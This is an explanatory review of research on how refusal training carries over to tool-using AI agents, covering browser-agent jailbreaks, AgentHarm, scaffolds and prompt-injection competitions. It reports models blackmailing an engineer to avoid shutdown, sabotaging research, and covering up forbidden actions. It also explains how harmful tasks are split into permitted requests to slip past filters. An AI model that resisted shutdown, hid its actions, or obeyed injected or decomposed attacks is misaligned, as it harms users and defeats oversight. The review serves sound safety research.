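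A signal that predicts a tool call is weak evidence of what causes the call, because both may depend on how the request is worded. In a study of web-page retrieval, Nawal and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish harmful requests that led to a tool call from neutral rewrites that also led to one. A classifier that saw only the request's text reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, while scores along a single internal direction reached between 0.69 and 0.90.

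Gupta and colleagues therefore intervened with activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with tools but overwrote one quantity, its activation along the refusal direction, with the value from the matching chat prompt. Each model answered 300 harmful prompts with and without the patch:

| Model | Forbidden calls that the patch stopped | Forbidden calls replaced by a permitted call | Forbidden share of the calls still made |
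|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 80% |
| Command R7B | 34% | 6% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% | 96% |

In four of the five models, most forbidden calls still went ahead after the patch. Gemma is the exception, but it and Command R7B each made only about 40 forbidden calls before the patch, so their percentages are rough. When the patch did work, the model usually made no call at all rather than a permitted one. The refusal direction therefore seems to influence whether a model acts much more than which action it takes. A train-booking agent with its signal restored might use the booking service less often, but most of the bookings it did make would still be forbidden.

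Pushing the activations further along the direction had a similar limitation. In Mistral and Llama, a push strong enough to prevent nearly all forbidden calls also prevented 87% to 90% of harmless ones. A gentler push in Mistral cut the rate of forbidden calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. No strength in any model prevented nearly all forbidden calls without also preventing many harmless ones or garbling the output.

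One possible reason for these weak results is that Gupta and colleagues did not always have a good refusal direction to restore. When they erased each model's direction in ordinary chat, refusals of harmful requests fell in Command R7B, Mistral and Llama, as the original method predicts. But refusals rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. The original method also rejects a direction if erasing it noticeably changes the model's output on harmless prompts, and only Command R7B's direction passed that check. Gupta and colleagues had picked the layer where harmful and harmless prompts lay furthest apart. In Qwen and Llama, directions from some other layers would have passed.

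Command R7B is therefore the fairest test. Its direction controls chat refusals reasonably well, yet the patch stopped only about a third of forbidden calls.

The direction may also change when tools are present. Gupta and colleagues computed a second direction from the prompts with tools and compared it with the chat direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was between 0.74 and 0.80 in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, but 0.39 in Command R7B and 0.21 in Llama. In those last two models, the patch may have restored a signal along a direction that matters less once the model has tools. This would fit Pan and colleagues' finding that a new direction separated requests better in a smaller Llama agent.

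Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate processes. The usual method compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, rather than refusals with answers, so the direction it finds could reflect recognition only. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) provides some evidence of a split. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, one direction in the activations separated harmful from harmless requests very cleanly, but it was almost unrelated to the direction on which refusal depended (cosine 0.16). Across the four models studied, refusal depended on harmfulness in two and on moral content more broadly in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

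If the two processes are separate, an agent could recognize that a request is harmful and still make the tool call. But the processes were less separate in the models Gupta and colleagues studied. They compared harmful requests that a model refused with ones it answered, and the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of between 0.69 and 0.86 with the usual refusal direction.

The remaining forbidden calls may occur because refusal also depends on other directions, layers or prompt positions that the patch did not change. Some failures may also be due to the wording of the prompts rather than the tools, since the matched prompts differed in both.

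Whatever weakens refusals around tools, models with tools remain sensitive to harm. Nawal and colleagues took 147 harmful requests and altered one part at a time. Replacing the harmful operation with a neutral one such as "describe" changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for neutralising the topic and 7 for removing the specific details. When they kept the harmful topic but asked for something protective or educational, six of their seven models called the tool almost every time. Whether models call a tool already depends partly on what the user wants done, which suggests that training could strengthen that dependence.

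### Refusal training without tools

Nawal and colleagues tested this by giving each of their seven models extra refusal training on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with ordinary answers. None of the examples mentioned a tool. The researchers then repeated their web-page test with both its harmful and harmless requests. None of the harmful requests had appeared in training.

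| Model | Harmful requests with a tool call, before | After | Harmless requests with a tool call, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0% | 0% |

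In the first three models, training on written refusals clearly reduced harmful tool calls and barely affected harmless ones. This experiment is close to a proper test for a coverage gap, and it contradicts the strongest version of the coverage-gap claim, that teaching a model what to say has no effect on what it does. But the training covered tool calls only partly, since even in the best result the model still called the tool for 28% of harmful requests.

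In the last three models, the training broke tool use. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for any request, and Qwen kept repeating the special text that marks a tool call. Counting only harmful calls would make Granite and Mistral-7B look the most successful. Llama-3.2-3B falls between the two groups because it made about a fifth fewer harmless calls after training.

The failures may come more from this training recipe than from refusal training in general. Nawal and colleagues trained all seven models with the same settings, once each, on only 160 examples. A company training a commercial model would adjust the settings until the model could still use tools. The study also had no comparison copy trained on the harmless examples alone, so part of the drop could come from any training that leaves out tools. This is unlikely to explain much in the first three models, because their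 harmless calls hardly fell.

Another of their experiments may help explain why fine-tuning worked better in some of the three models than in others. They computed a direction from written refusals and ordinary answers, with no tool present, then shifted the activations along it at the point where the model either calls the tool or doesn't. Compared with a random direction, this lowered the call rate by 71 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 33 in Hermes and 6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning lowered it by 62, 55 and 20 points, which puts the models in the same order. In Qwen, the same kind of intervention raised the call rate by 12 points. Refusal training may carry over to tool calls to the extent that a model already uses the same internal signal for both, but three usable models are too few to establish that.

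The size of the safety benefit is uncertain because the experiment measured calls to a tool that only reads web pages. A model that stops fetching a page may still answer harmfully from memory, as Mistral-7B often did before the training. Nobody has shown that the same training would reduce harmful payments or deletions by as much.

### Training on advice, stories and unused tools

Developers of commercial models can use far more than 160 safety examples, and more varied data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic learned when the safety training of its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, proved inadequate for agents. In tests with fictional dilemmas, these models sometimes took seriously harmful actions. In one test, an agent with access to a company's email learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and some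 models blackmailed the engineer.

Unlike in the tests with harmful requests, no user asks for the blackmail here; the model chooses it as a way to pursue a goal. These tests are still relevant to whether training on conversation carries over to actions, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some other part of the training had encouraged the misbehaviour, but concluded that the main problem was this gap in safety training. They think the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training, including stories about dangerous AIs, when safety training doesn't cover a situation. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

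Training on similar dilemmas worked much better when the examples included ethical reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 examples in which an agent resisted such a temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the agent in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

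A chat-only dataset of 3 million tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text) matched the result that had taken about 85 million tokens of agent dilemmas. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer without using any tools. So training on text alone can greatly change what a model does with tools.

However, it did so only when the answers were good. Claude drafted each answer in the data, then revised it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the revision, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%. This suggests that short refusals may help less, since they teach a model to decline with little explanation of why. But Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model on refusals alone and test it on the same dilemmas, so the comparison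 is indirect.

Training on documents also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, none of them written to resemble the tests. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% of runs. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a developer's behavioural guidelines before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which guidelines the documents described. The method also substantially reduced harmful actions in agent tests.

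Kutasov and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the findings on tool specifications. They took training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request, left the request unchanged, and added tool definitions that the model never needed, along with longer, more varied system prompts. Models trained partly on these conversations improved faster on the agent dilemmas than models trained only on the simple conversations. The gain was small but statistically significant, and the design can't separate the effect of the tool definitions from the effect of the new system prompts.

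If schemas are a cue to act because models mostly see them in examples where acting is right, then training on refusals that include schemas should weaken the cue. The improvement is consistent with this, but Kutasov and colleagues did not measure activations, and Pan and colleagues did not retrain their models. Doing both in one experiment would show whether adding schemas to refusal training restores the lost separation between harmful and harmless requests.

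Other recent evidence suggests that well-designed training can carry over to new tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is encouraging for problems that a benchmark already measures, but a fix probably carries over more easily to another test of the same problem than from chat to tool calls.

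Anthropic's own researchers remain cautious. Kutasov and colleagues note that they worked mostly with small and mid-sized Claude models and tested a limited set of scenarios. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

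Lindsey's assessment is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it is compatible with Anthropic's successes because those depended heavily on the kind of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on artificial dilemmas and almost stopped blackmailing in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to receive the broader methods.

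## How scaffolds and multi-step tasks change measured safety

A deployed agent's scaffold usually gives the model web pages, a record of earlier steps and standing instructions, along with the request and a list of tools. One task may take dozens of calls to the model. In 2024, two research teams tested whether refusals persist under these conditions and found that they often did not, but a much larger study in 2026 found that two common scaffolds hardly changed safety scores.

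### Browser agents

Kumar, Lau and colleagues asked whether a model that refuses a harmful request in chat also refuses it when it controls a web browser. They released the study in 2024 as *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* and published it in 2025 as *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*.

The study used 100 harmful browser tasks, each matched with a chat request. In 47 of them, the agent had to write something harmful and spread it, usually by email or on social media. In the other 53, the harm came from a series of actions, such as repeatedly clicking an advert to defraud the advertiser. Most tasks ran on imitation websites so that nothing reached the public. Agents were scored on whether they attempted the harm, even if they failed. An AI judge assessed this for 90 tasks, and a program counted actions such as clicks for the other 10.

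GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests as a chatbot but attempted 74% as a browser agent in OpenHands, a publicly available scaffold. GPT-4-turbo attempted 67% as an agent, and the other six models attempted between 10% and 25%. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only slightly more as agents than as chatbots. The often-quoted 74% is therefore the worst of eight results. Rewording the requests to get around refusals made all the models attempt more of them, raising GPT-4o's total to 98 of the 100 tasks and that of OpenAI's o1-preview from 13 to 63.

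Kumar and colleagues tested which part of the scaffold weakened refusals. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens before each chat request weakened only Gemini 1.5's refusals. Giving the models tools without the browser scaffold left refusals about as strong as in chat, but Rodríguez and colleagues later found that all eight open-weight models they tested refused less once they could see tools. Kumar and colleagues tested mostly commercial models, which may have had refusal training with tools. They suggest that this training used short prompts and few browser tasks, so a long, multi-step browser session was unfamiliar.

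That explanation is plausible but untested. The study used only one scaffold, because the other candidate could not complete harmless tasks. The browser tasks also included details, such as a recipient's address, that the chat requests lacked. Some agents wrote a refusal and then kept clicking, a pattern the GAP benchmark later measured.

Other teams found similar gaps. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks in the research behind Capital One's *Why are web AI agents more vulnerable than standalone LLMs?* The same model refused all of them when it ran on its own. The survey also cites a study in which turning a model into a coding agent made attacks 1.6 times as successful on average.

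### AgentHarm

An agent that attempts a harmful task may still fail at it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how much of the task an agent completes. The benchmark has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, plus 330 variations. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools and has a harmless counterpart. For example, ordering a forged passport is paired with reporting a lost passport to a consulate.

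The harm score comes from a mostly automatic checklist. If the forbidden task were to book a train to York, for example, the checklist might cover whether the agent searched for trains, searched before booking, chose York and entered the right name. An agent that got only the name wrong would score 75%. The scores below are averages over the public test tasks. The last column shows scores with a single jailbreak prompt added, which the researchers adapted from chat.

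| Model | Refused | Harm score | Harm score with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1% | 82% | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 48% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78% | 16% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 14% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91% | 4% | 4% |

A low harm score can reflect incompetence as well as caution. Llama scored only 39% on the harmless tasks, partly because it had trouble writing tool calls in the required format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on the harmless tasks, and the jailbreak did not make it less capable, since it also scored 82% on the harmful tasks it no longer refused.

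Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote 76 of the tasks so that a chatbot could answer them without tools. GPT-4o refused 73% of the chat versions and 50% of the agent versions. The gap was only about 7 percentage points for each of three Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, refused 95.5% in chat and 88.6% as an agent.

Changing the standing instructions made a larger difference than this gap. The default instructions were to call all the necessary tools and not ask follow-up questions. When the researchers added a two-sentence instruction to refuse malicious or illegal requests, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 49% to 83% and its harm score fell from 48% to 17%. Mistral Large 2 improved much less, to 33% refusals, and the jailbreak eliminated that improvement.

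Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, ran two models as plain tool-calling agents on the same benchmark and recorded harm scores of 31% for GPT-4o and 11% for the newer GPT-5. Both figures are dated, because GPT-5 is no longer current.

They also report that neither model refused a single harmful task, which seems inconsistent with the 49% refusal rate that Andriushchenko and colleagues found for GPT-4o. The difference may come from how they counted refusals. The plain agents had no refusal tool, and a count based on that tool would miss refusals expressed in words. An agent that scores 11% without refusing must be failing or avoiding most of each task in some other way.

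Agarwal and colleagues then changed the scaffold without changing either model. They used a new prompt inviting the model to check whether an action was safe before taking it, and added a tool that let it end the task with a refusal. Refusals of harmful tasks rose above 90% for both models, and GPT-4o's harm score fell to 7%. However, refusals of harmless tasks also rose, from none to 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5. A scaffold can therefore strengthen refusals as well as weaken them.

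### Sixty thousand answers with and without a scaffold

Both 2024 studies compared chat requests with differently worded agent tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) avoided this difference in wording by sending six models the same test questions directly and through three scaffolds. The models, in their February 2026 versions, were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plan and analysed 60,112 answers.

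The questions came from four sets of public benchmarks. One measures social bias, another truthfulness, and a third sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The fourth mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, to identify models that refuse too much.

| Configuration | How the model answers | Safe answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call with the question | 75.9% | – |
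| ReAct | Reasons in steps and may use a calculator, a text search and a notepad | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question into parts, answers each separately, then combines the answers | 68.6% | −7.3 |

The changes are calculated from unrounded figures. Before collecting data, Gringras decided to treat any change within 2 points as negligible. ReAct and the critic both met that standard, but map-reduce did not. Its fall of 7.3 points means about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

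Much of that fall seems to come from damage to the questions. The bias, truthfulness and sycophancy tests are multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. Gringras traced 423 of the prompts sent to the separate parts and found options in only 8, although about half the original questions had them. The model then had to choose an option by combining answers it had written without seeing the options. Putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four models but none of it in Llama 4. A company using this scaffold would still get the worse answers, but those answers don't show that the model had become more willing to do harm.

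Question format changed scores even without splitting. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the safety score by 5 points for bias, 6 for truthfulness and 20 for sycophancy, but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 9 points. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones. Either way, a developer could change a published safety score more by switching the question format than by adding ReAct or a critic.

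The scoring method also affected the refusal count. When Gringras replaced the AI judge with a keyword search for refusals, four of five secondary findings were overstated, reversed or produced entirely by the search. A keyword search can misclassify an agent's long reasoning as partial compliance.

### Why models moved in opposite directions

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised the average share of independent answers by 0.4 points, but the effect varied widely between models. The share fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

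The likeliest explanation concerns what each model copied into the smaller questions. A sycophancy question begins with a user's description of themselves, often including their politics, and then asks for the model's opinion. If the model leaves the user's views out when it splits the question, the separate parts can't pander to them. Opus copied such views in about 50% of cases and Llama in about 26%. Both models agreed with the user far more often when they had copied them:

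| Model | Independent answers, direct | Map-reduce, views left out | Map-reduce, views copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 46% | 19% |
| Llama 4 | 11% | 36% | 12% |

Llama nearly always agreed with users in the direct test, so a scaffold that usually hid their views could only help. Opus agreed less often in that test, which left more room for its result to worsen, and it hid users' views less often. This pattern is a correlation, and Gringras looked for it after seeing the results. A model may copy the user's views mainly on questions where it would have agreed anyway, and the final step still shows the model the full original question, including those views.

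A scaffold's instructions can also raise some scores and lower others. The critic had instructions to look for biased, sycophantic or false answers. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage clearly gave the answer, but rose slightly on questions where the correct answer was that it couldn't be determined. In a follow-up, strong instructions to check for bias made models answer "cannot be determined" to 31.6% of the clear questions, up from 9.4%. Strong instructions to check for misconceptions raised truthfulness scores in all six models. Mild and strong instructions used the same number of model calls, so the differences came from the prompts.

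### What bias and truthfulness tests leave out

Very little of this evidence concerns catastrophic misuse. The bias, truthfulness and sycophancy tests don't involve users trying to do harm. A model can do well on all three and still help with a fraud, and accuracy makes it more useful to a criminal. Gringras describes the properties these tests measure as "proxy" properties and leaves out weapons, hacking and deception, partly because testing them could reveal new methods of attack.

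The tools were also harmless, since a calculator, a text search and a notepad can't send money or delete a file. Only 24% of the ReAct runs used any of them. The reassuring result for ReAct is therefore mostly evidence about step-by-step reasoning and has little bearing on an agent with access to a company's payment card.

The over-refusal test comes closest to measuring misuse, because 125 of its 500 prompts are harmful requests. Map-reduce raised the average score on this test by 8.4 points. But a model's score can rise even if it refuses fewer harmful requests, because it gains points for answering the 375 harmless ones. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of the harmful prompts when given them directly but 83.2% through map-reduce, a drop of about 14 prompts.

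### Malicious users and injected instructions

In AgentHarm and the browser study, the user intends the harm. A third party can also attack an innocent user's agent by hiding an instruction in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Refusal training mainly targets malicious users, because it teaches a model to recognise requests for harmful things. But an injected instruction may ask for something ordinary. Suppose a firm allows its agent to book trains, and an employee asks it only to look up times to York. If the timetable page contains a hidden line telling the agent to buy a first-class ticket, the purchase will look permissible, even though the employee never asked for it. To resist, the agent must keep track of whose instructions it is following, and a model could refuse every harmful request in chat without having learned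 to do this.

A public competition in March and April 2025 measured both kinds of attack. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, and several AI developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models break rules in 44 simulated workplaces. In one, the participant posed as a patient and tried to get an AI medical assistant to open someone else's records. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour it faced.

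The organisers also worked out how often attacks succeeded per session, which gives higher rates than counting single attempts:

| What the agent did wrong | Malicious user | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Adopted a goal against its rules | 7.0% | – |
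| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

In this competition, malicious users got agents to take forbidden actions about as rarely as they got them to write forbidden text. When instructions were injected into material the agents read, forbidden actions were more than twice as common as forbidden text. Giving a model tools was therefore most dangerous when the instructions were injected. The comparison is rough because participants chose their own targets and methods, and the workplaces differed between categories.

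A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The competition's organisers saw a similar pattern when they replayed 4,700 selected successful attacks against 19 models. A single attempt produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts produced nearly all of them in most models. These rates are higher than a beginner would achieve, because the attacks had already worked at least once. But the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

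More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and extra reasoning time made no consistent difference. These models are now several generations old, and there are signs that developers can train models to resist such attacks. Agarwal and colleagues found GPT-5 much more resistant to injected instructions than the small open-weight models they set out to train. Training those small models on agent tasks that included injections raised their refusals of injected instructions by up to 25 points.

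### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they asked models to do different things. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that a model's answers about described situations may not predict what it does as an agent. A questionnaire might state that company policy forbids booking trains, then ask whether the model would book one. An agent might have to find that rule in a travel policy, among emails, calendar entries and chat messages. It can also take actions that nobody listed as options, and each action changes what it sees next.

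Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence for this is still preliminary. If they are right, the small changes Gringras found under the ReAct and critic scaffolds show that questionnaire answers stay mostly the same, but leave open whether refusals of real tasks would too. By the same reasoning, the poor scores under map-reduce don't show that an agent would do more harm.

Scaffolds also differ in how they affect measured safety. ReAct and the critic scaffold gave the model the whole question, while map-reduce lost part of it. AgentHarm's default prompt urged the model to use tools, and adding two sentences reversed much of the drop in GPT-4o's measured safety. The information and instructions the model receives seem to matter more than whether a scaffold is used.

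The studies' results are closest on plainly harmful requests, the only kind of test they share. Llama 4's refusal rate was 11 percentage points lower through map-reduce than when it was asked directly. In AgentHarm, refusal rates were lower for agents than in chat, by about 7 points for the Claude models and 23 for GPT-4o. These drops are serious for anyone deploying an agent, but they are much smaller than GPT-4o's jump from 12% to 74% in the browser study.

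## How a harmful task can be split into permitted requests

A map-reduce scaffold splits every question it receives, regardless of the user's intent. Someone who expects a refusal can split a task on purpose, asking a model for the parts and combining the answers elsewhere. Researchers call this task decomposition, and it requires no jailbreak because the model's developer permits each request.

Naming the thief in a detective game can stand in for the harmful task. The suspects are the cook, the gardener, the doctor and the butler, and the printed clues say that the thief is left-handed and was in the library at nine o'clock. A model has read the full case file, but its developer has trained it never to reveal the thief, so it refuses when a player asks who did it. The player then asks in one chat who was in the library at nine, and the model names the cook and the gardener. In another chat,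 the player asks which suspects are left-handed, and the model names the gardener and the doctor. Neither answer identifies the thief on its own, but the player can combine them to work out that it was the gardener.

### Two safe answers and an unsafe pair

A safeguard that checks each answer separately can't rule this out. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) gives a proof only a few lines long. Suppose a conclusion follows only from two facts together:

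library list + left-handed list → thief

A set of answers is safe if the thief's name doesn't follow from it. The library list and the left-handed list are each safe alone because the rule requires both, but a set that contains both is unsafe. Two safe sets can therefore combine into an unsafe one whenever a conclusion depends on several facts.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the same result for AI agents that pool their abilities. Spera concedes that the idea is old. It was implicit in the logic of the 1970s, and security specialists have spent decades studying attackers who combine individually harmless permissions. For AI, the result means that a more accurate filter doesn't solve the problem as long as it checks one answer at a time. The developer could forbid the library list itself, but the model would then also refuse people with an innocent interest in the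 library.

The theorem shows that such combinations can exist, not how common they are. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 task records from public tool-use benchmarks included a step that needed several things at once. The structure is therefore common in ordinary work, but we can infer little from this about how often it leads to harm.

A program can quickly check a whole set of answers if somebody has written down all the rules. The game's developer has such a list, but nobody has a complete one for fraud or weapons. A player who uses separate chats also hides which answers belong together.

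### The argument against censoring outputs

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that filtering can't guarantee safety. They define censorship as a function that leaves a text unchanged if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. Their argument has three parts, and only the last depends on splitting a harmful task into permitted requests.

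Glukhov and colleagues begin with rules about what a text means, such as a ban on instructions for crime. When the text is a computer program, a filter has to work out what the program would do. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can do this reliably for every program. They accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

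If a user and a model share a code that the filter can't decode, any innocent sentence could stand for a forbidden one, so the filter could catch every forbidden meaning only by blocking everything. This proof assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes and that the filter checks only the answer. It doesn't cover filters that also check the request, such as Anthropic's newer classifier.

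Splitting a task gets past that kind of filter too, because the requests are as harmless as the answers. Glukhov and colleagues call the method a mosaic prompt and write the forbidden text *w* as a structure *S* applied to permitted pieces:

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

In the game, the pieces are the two lists, and the structure is the rule that the thief appears on both. The filter processes each list in a separate chat, but it may never process the rule, which the player may never write down. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described the same loophole in his robot fiction, where several robots each carry out an innocent-looking step and together poison someone.

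Even a model with only two permitted replies could leak a secret. Two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one suspect out of four, and a longer secret takes more questions. This works only if the filter allows some odd requests.

The argument is weaker when the user doesn't know how to combine the model's answers. A model that will name any letter of the alphabet doesn't help a user find a secret word, because the user would already need to know the word to put the letters in order. But this protection is unreliable. The model will sometimes explain how to combine its answers, and if they go to a tool instead of a person, the tool may combine them.

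Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and rely more on measures such as access controls and user monitoring. The version of their paper published at a machine-learning conference, *Position* (2024), also proposes filters that check a text's form instead of its meaning. The strictest such filter would allow only a fixed menu of requests and replies. A developer could then, in principle, check every combination, but the model would be little more than a lookup table.

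The claim that defence is "in most cases futile" holds if the aim is a guarantee. A filter that can't provide one may still stop people who don't know how to split up a task or won't make the effort, and the proofs don't cover how many such people there are.

### Measuring what the answers give away

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues proposed a measure of how much a user learns from a model's answers taken together. It is based on a distinction between two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, such as the sentence "The gardener did it," and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to know who did it, whether or not the model ever names the culprit. This attacker can succeed partially, so a model that nobody can jailbreak may still reveal a lot to them.

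Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares the attacker's belief in the correct answer before the exchange (*p*₀) with the belief afterwards (*p*₁):

leakage = *p*₁ × ln(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀)

A player with four equally likely suspects starts with a 0.25 probability that the gardener is guilty. Suppose the model's answers raise it to 0.70, and the player still has some doubt because a witness may have misread the clock. The leakage is 0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.25) = 0.70 × 1.03, or about 0.72 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the player had become certain, the leakage would have been ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

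The first factor stops the measure from exaggerating small risks. A rise in belief from 0.001 to 0.009 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 are both ninefold, but the attacker in the first case still knows almost nothing. The formula gives about 0.02 nats for the first and 1.98 for the second.

It also shows why testing answers separately is misleading. If the witnesses are reliable, either the library list or the left-handed list alone raises the player's belief from 0.25 to 0.50, a leakage of 0.35 nats. Two separate tests would add up to 0.69 nats. But a player with both lists is certain, and the leakage is 1.39 nats, twice as much, because the second list reveals more to someone who already has the first.

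Glukhov and colleagues applied the measure to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, keeping only those that a safety filter flagged. They used a small model to try to extract the answers from a larger one protected by that filter. The small model either split each question into harmless-looking ones or used PAIR, an automated jailbreak that repeatedly rewords a forbidden request.

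| Small model | Subject | Leakage from splitting (nats) | Leakage from jailbreak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama-8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

Splitting leaked more information than the jailbreak in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry could easily be due to chance. It also set off the filter less often. With Mistral in biology, for example, the filter flagged 0.34 exchanges per attack for splitting and 1.15 for the jailbreak. The comparison covers only one jailbreak, and answering multiple-choice questions correctly is very different from being able to do harm. Still, it shows that an attacker can keep learning even when a filter works as designed on most exchanges.

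### The price of a guarantee

A developer who wants to limit the total leakage could start by limiting each answer. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if no single answer leaks more than ε on average, then *k* answers leak at most

*k*ε + (a term for dependence between the answers)

The extra term is zero when the answers are independent once the truth is fixed. The limit ε has to hold even for users who already know part of the solution. In the game, the left-handed list leaks 0.69 nats to a player who has the library list, so ε can't be 0.35, the value a separate test would give. With ε = 0.69, the bound for two answers is 1.39 nats, which is exactly what the player gets.

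To enforce such a limit, Glukhov and colleagues describe a deliberately simple safeguard. It passes on the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns a blank:

*t* = ε ÷ (the most that any answer could leak), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the developer wants ten answers to leak no more than 0.72 nats in total, and the worst single answer could leak 0.72. Each answer may then leak 0.072 on average, so *t* is 0.1 and nine requests in ten come back blank. Honest users get the same blanks, and the proof shows that the model's usefulness to them falls to 10% of its original level. Protecting against a thousand requests would reduce it to 0.1%.

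Less crude safeguards could do better, but another theorem limits what an honest user can learn under any of them to ε plus two allowances. One grows with the difference between the user's question and the forbidden one, and the other covers information that makes an attacker more confident of permissible conclusions. A guest who wants to know the age of the roof therefore need not lose much information, but a historian studying who used the library would lose a great deal. A vaccine researcher might too, if the forbidden subject were dangerous viruses.

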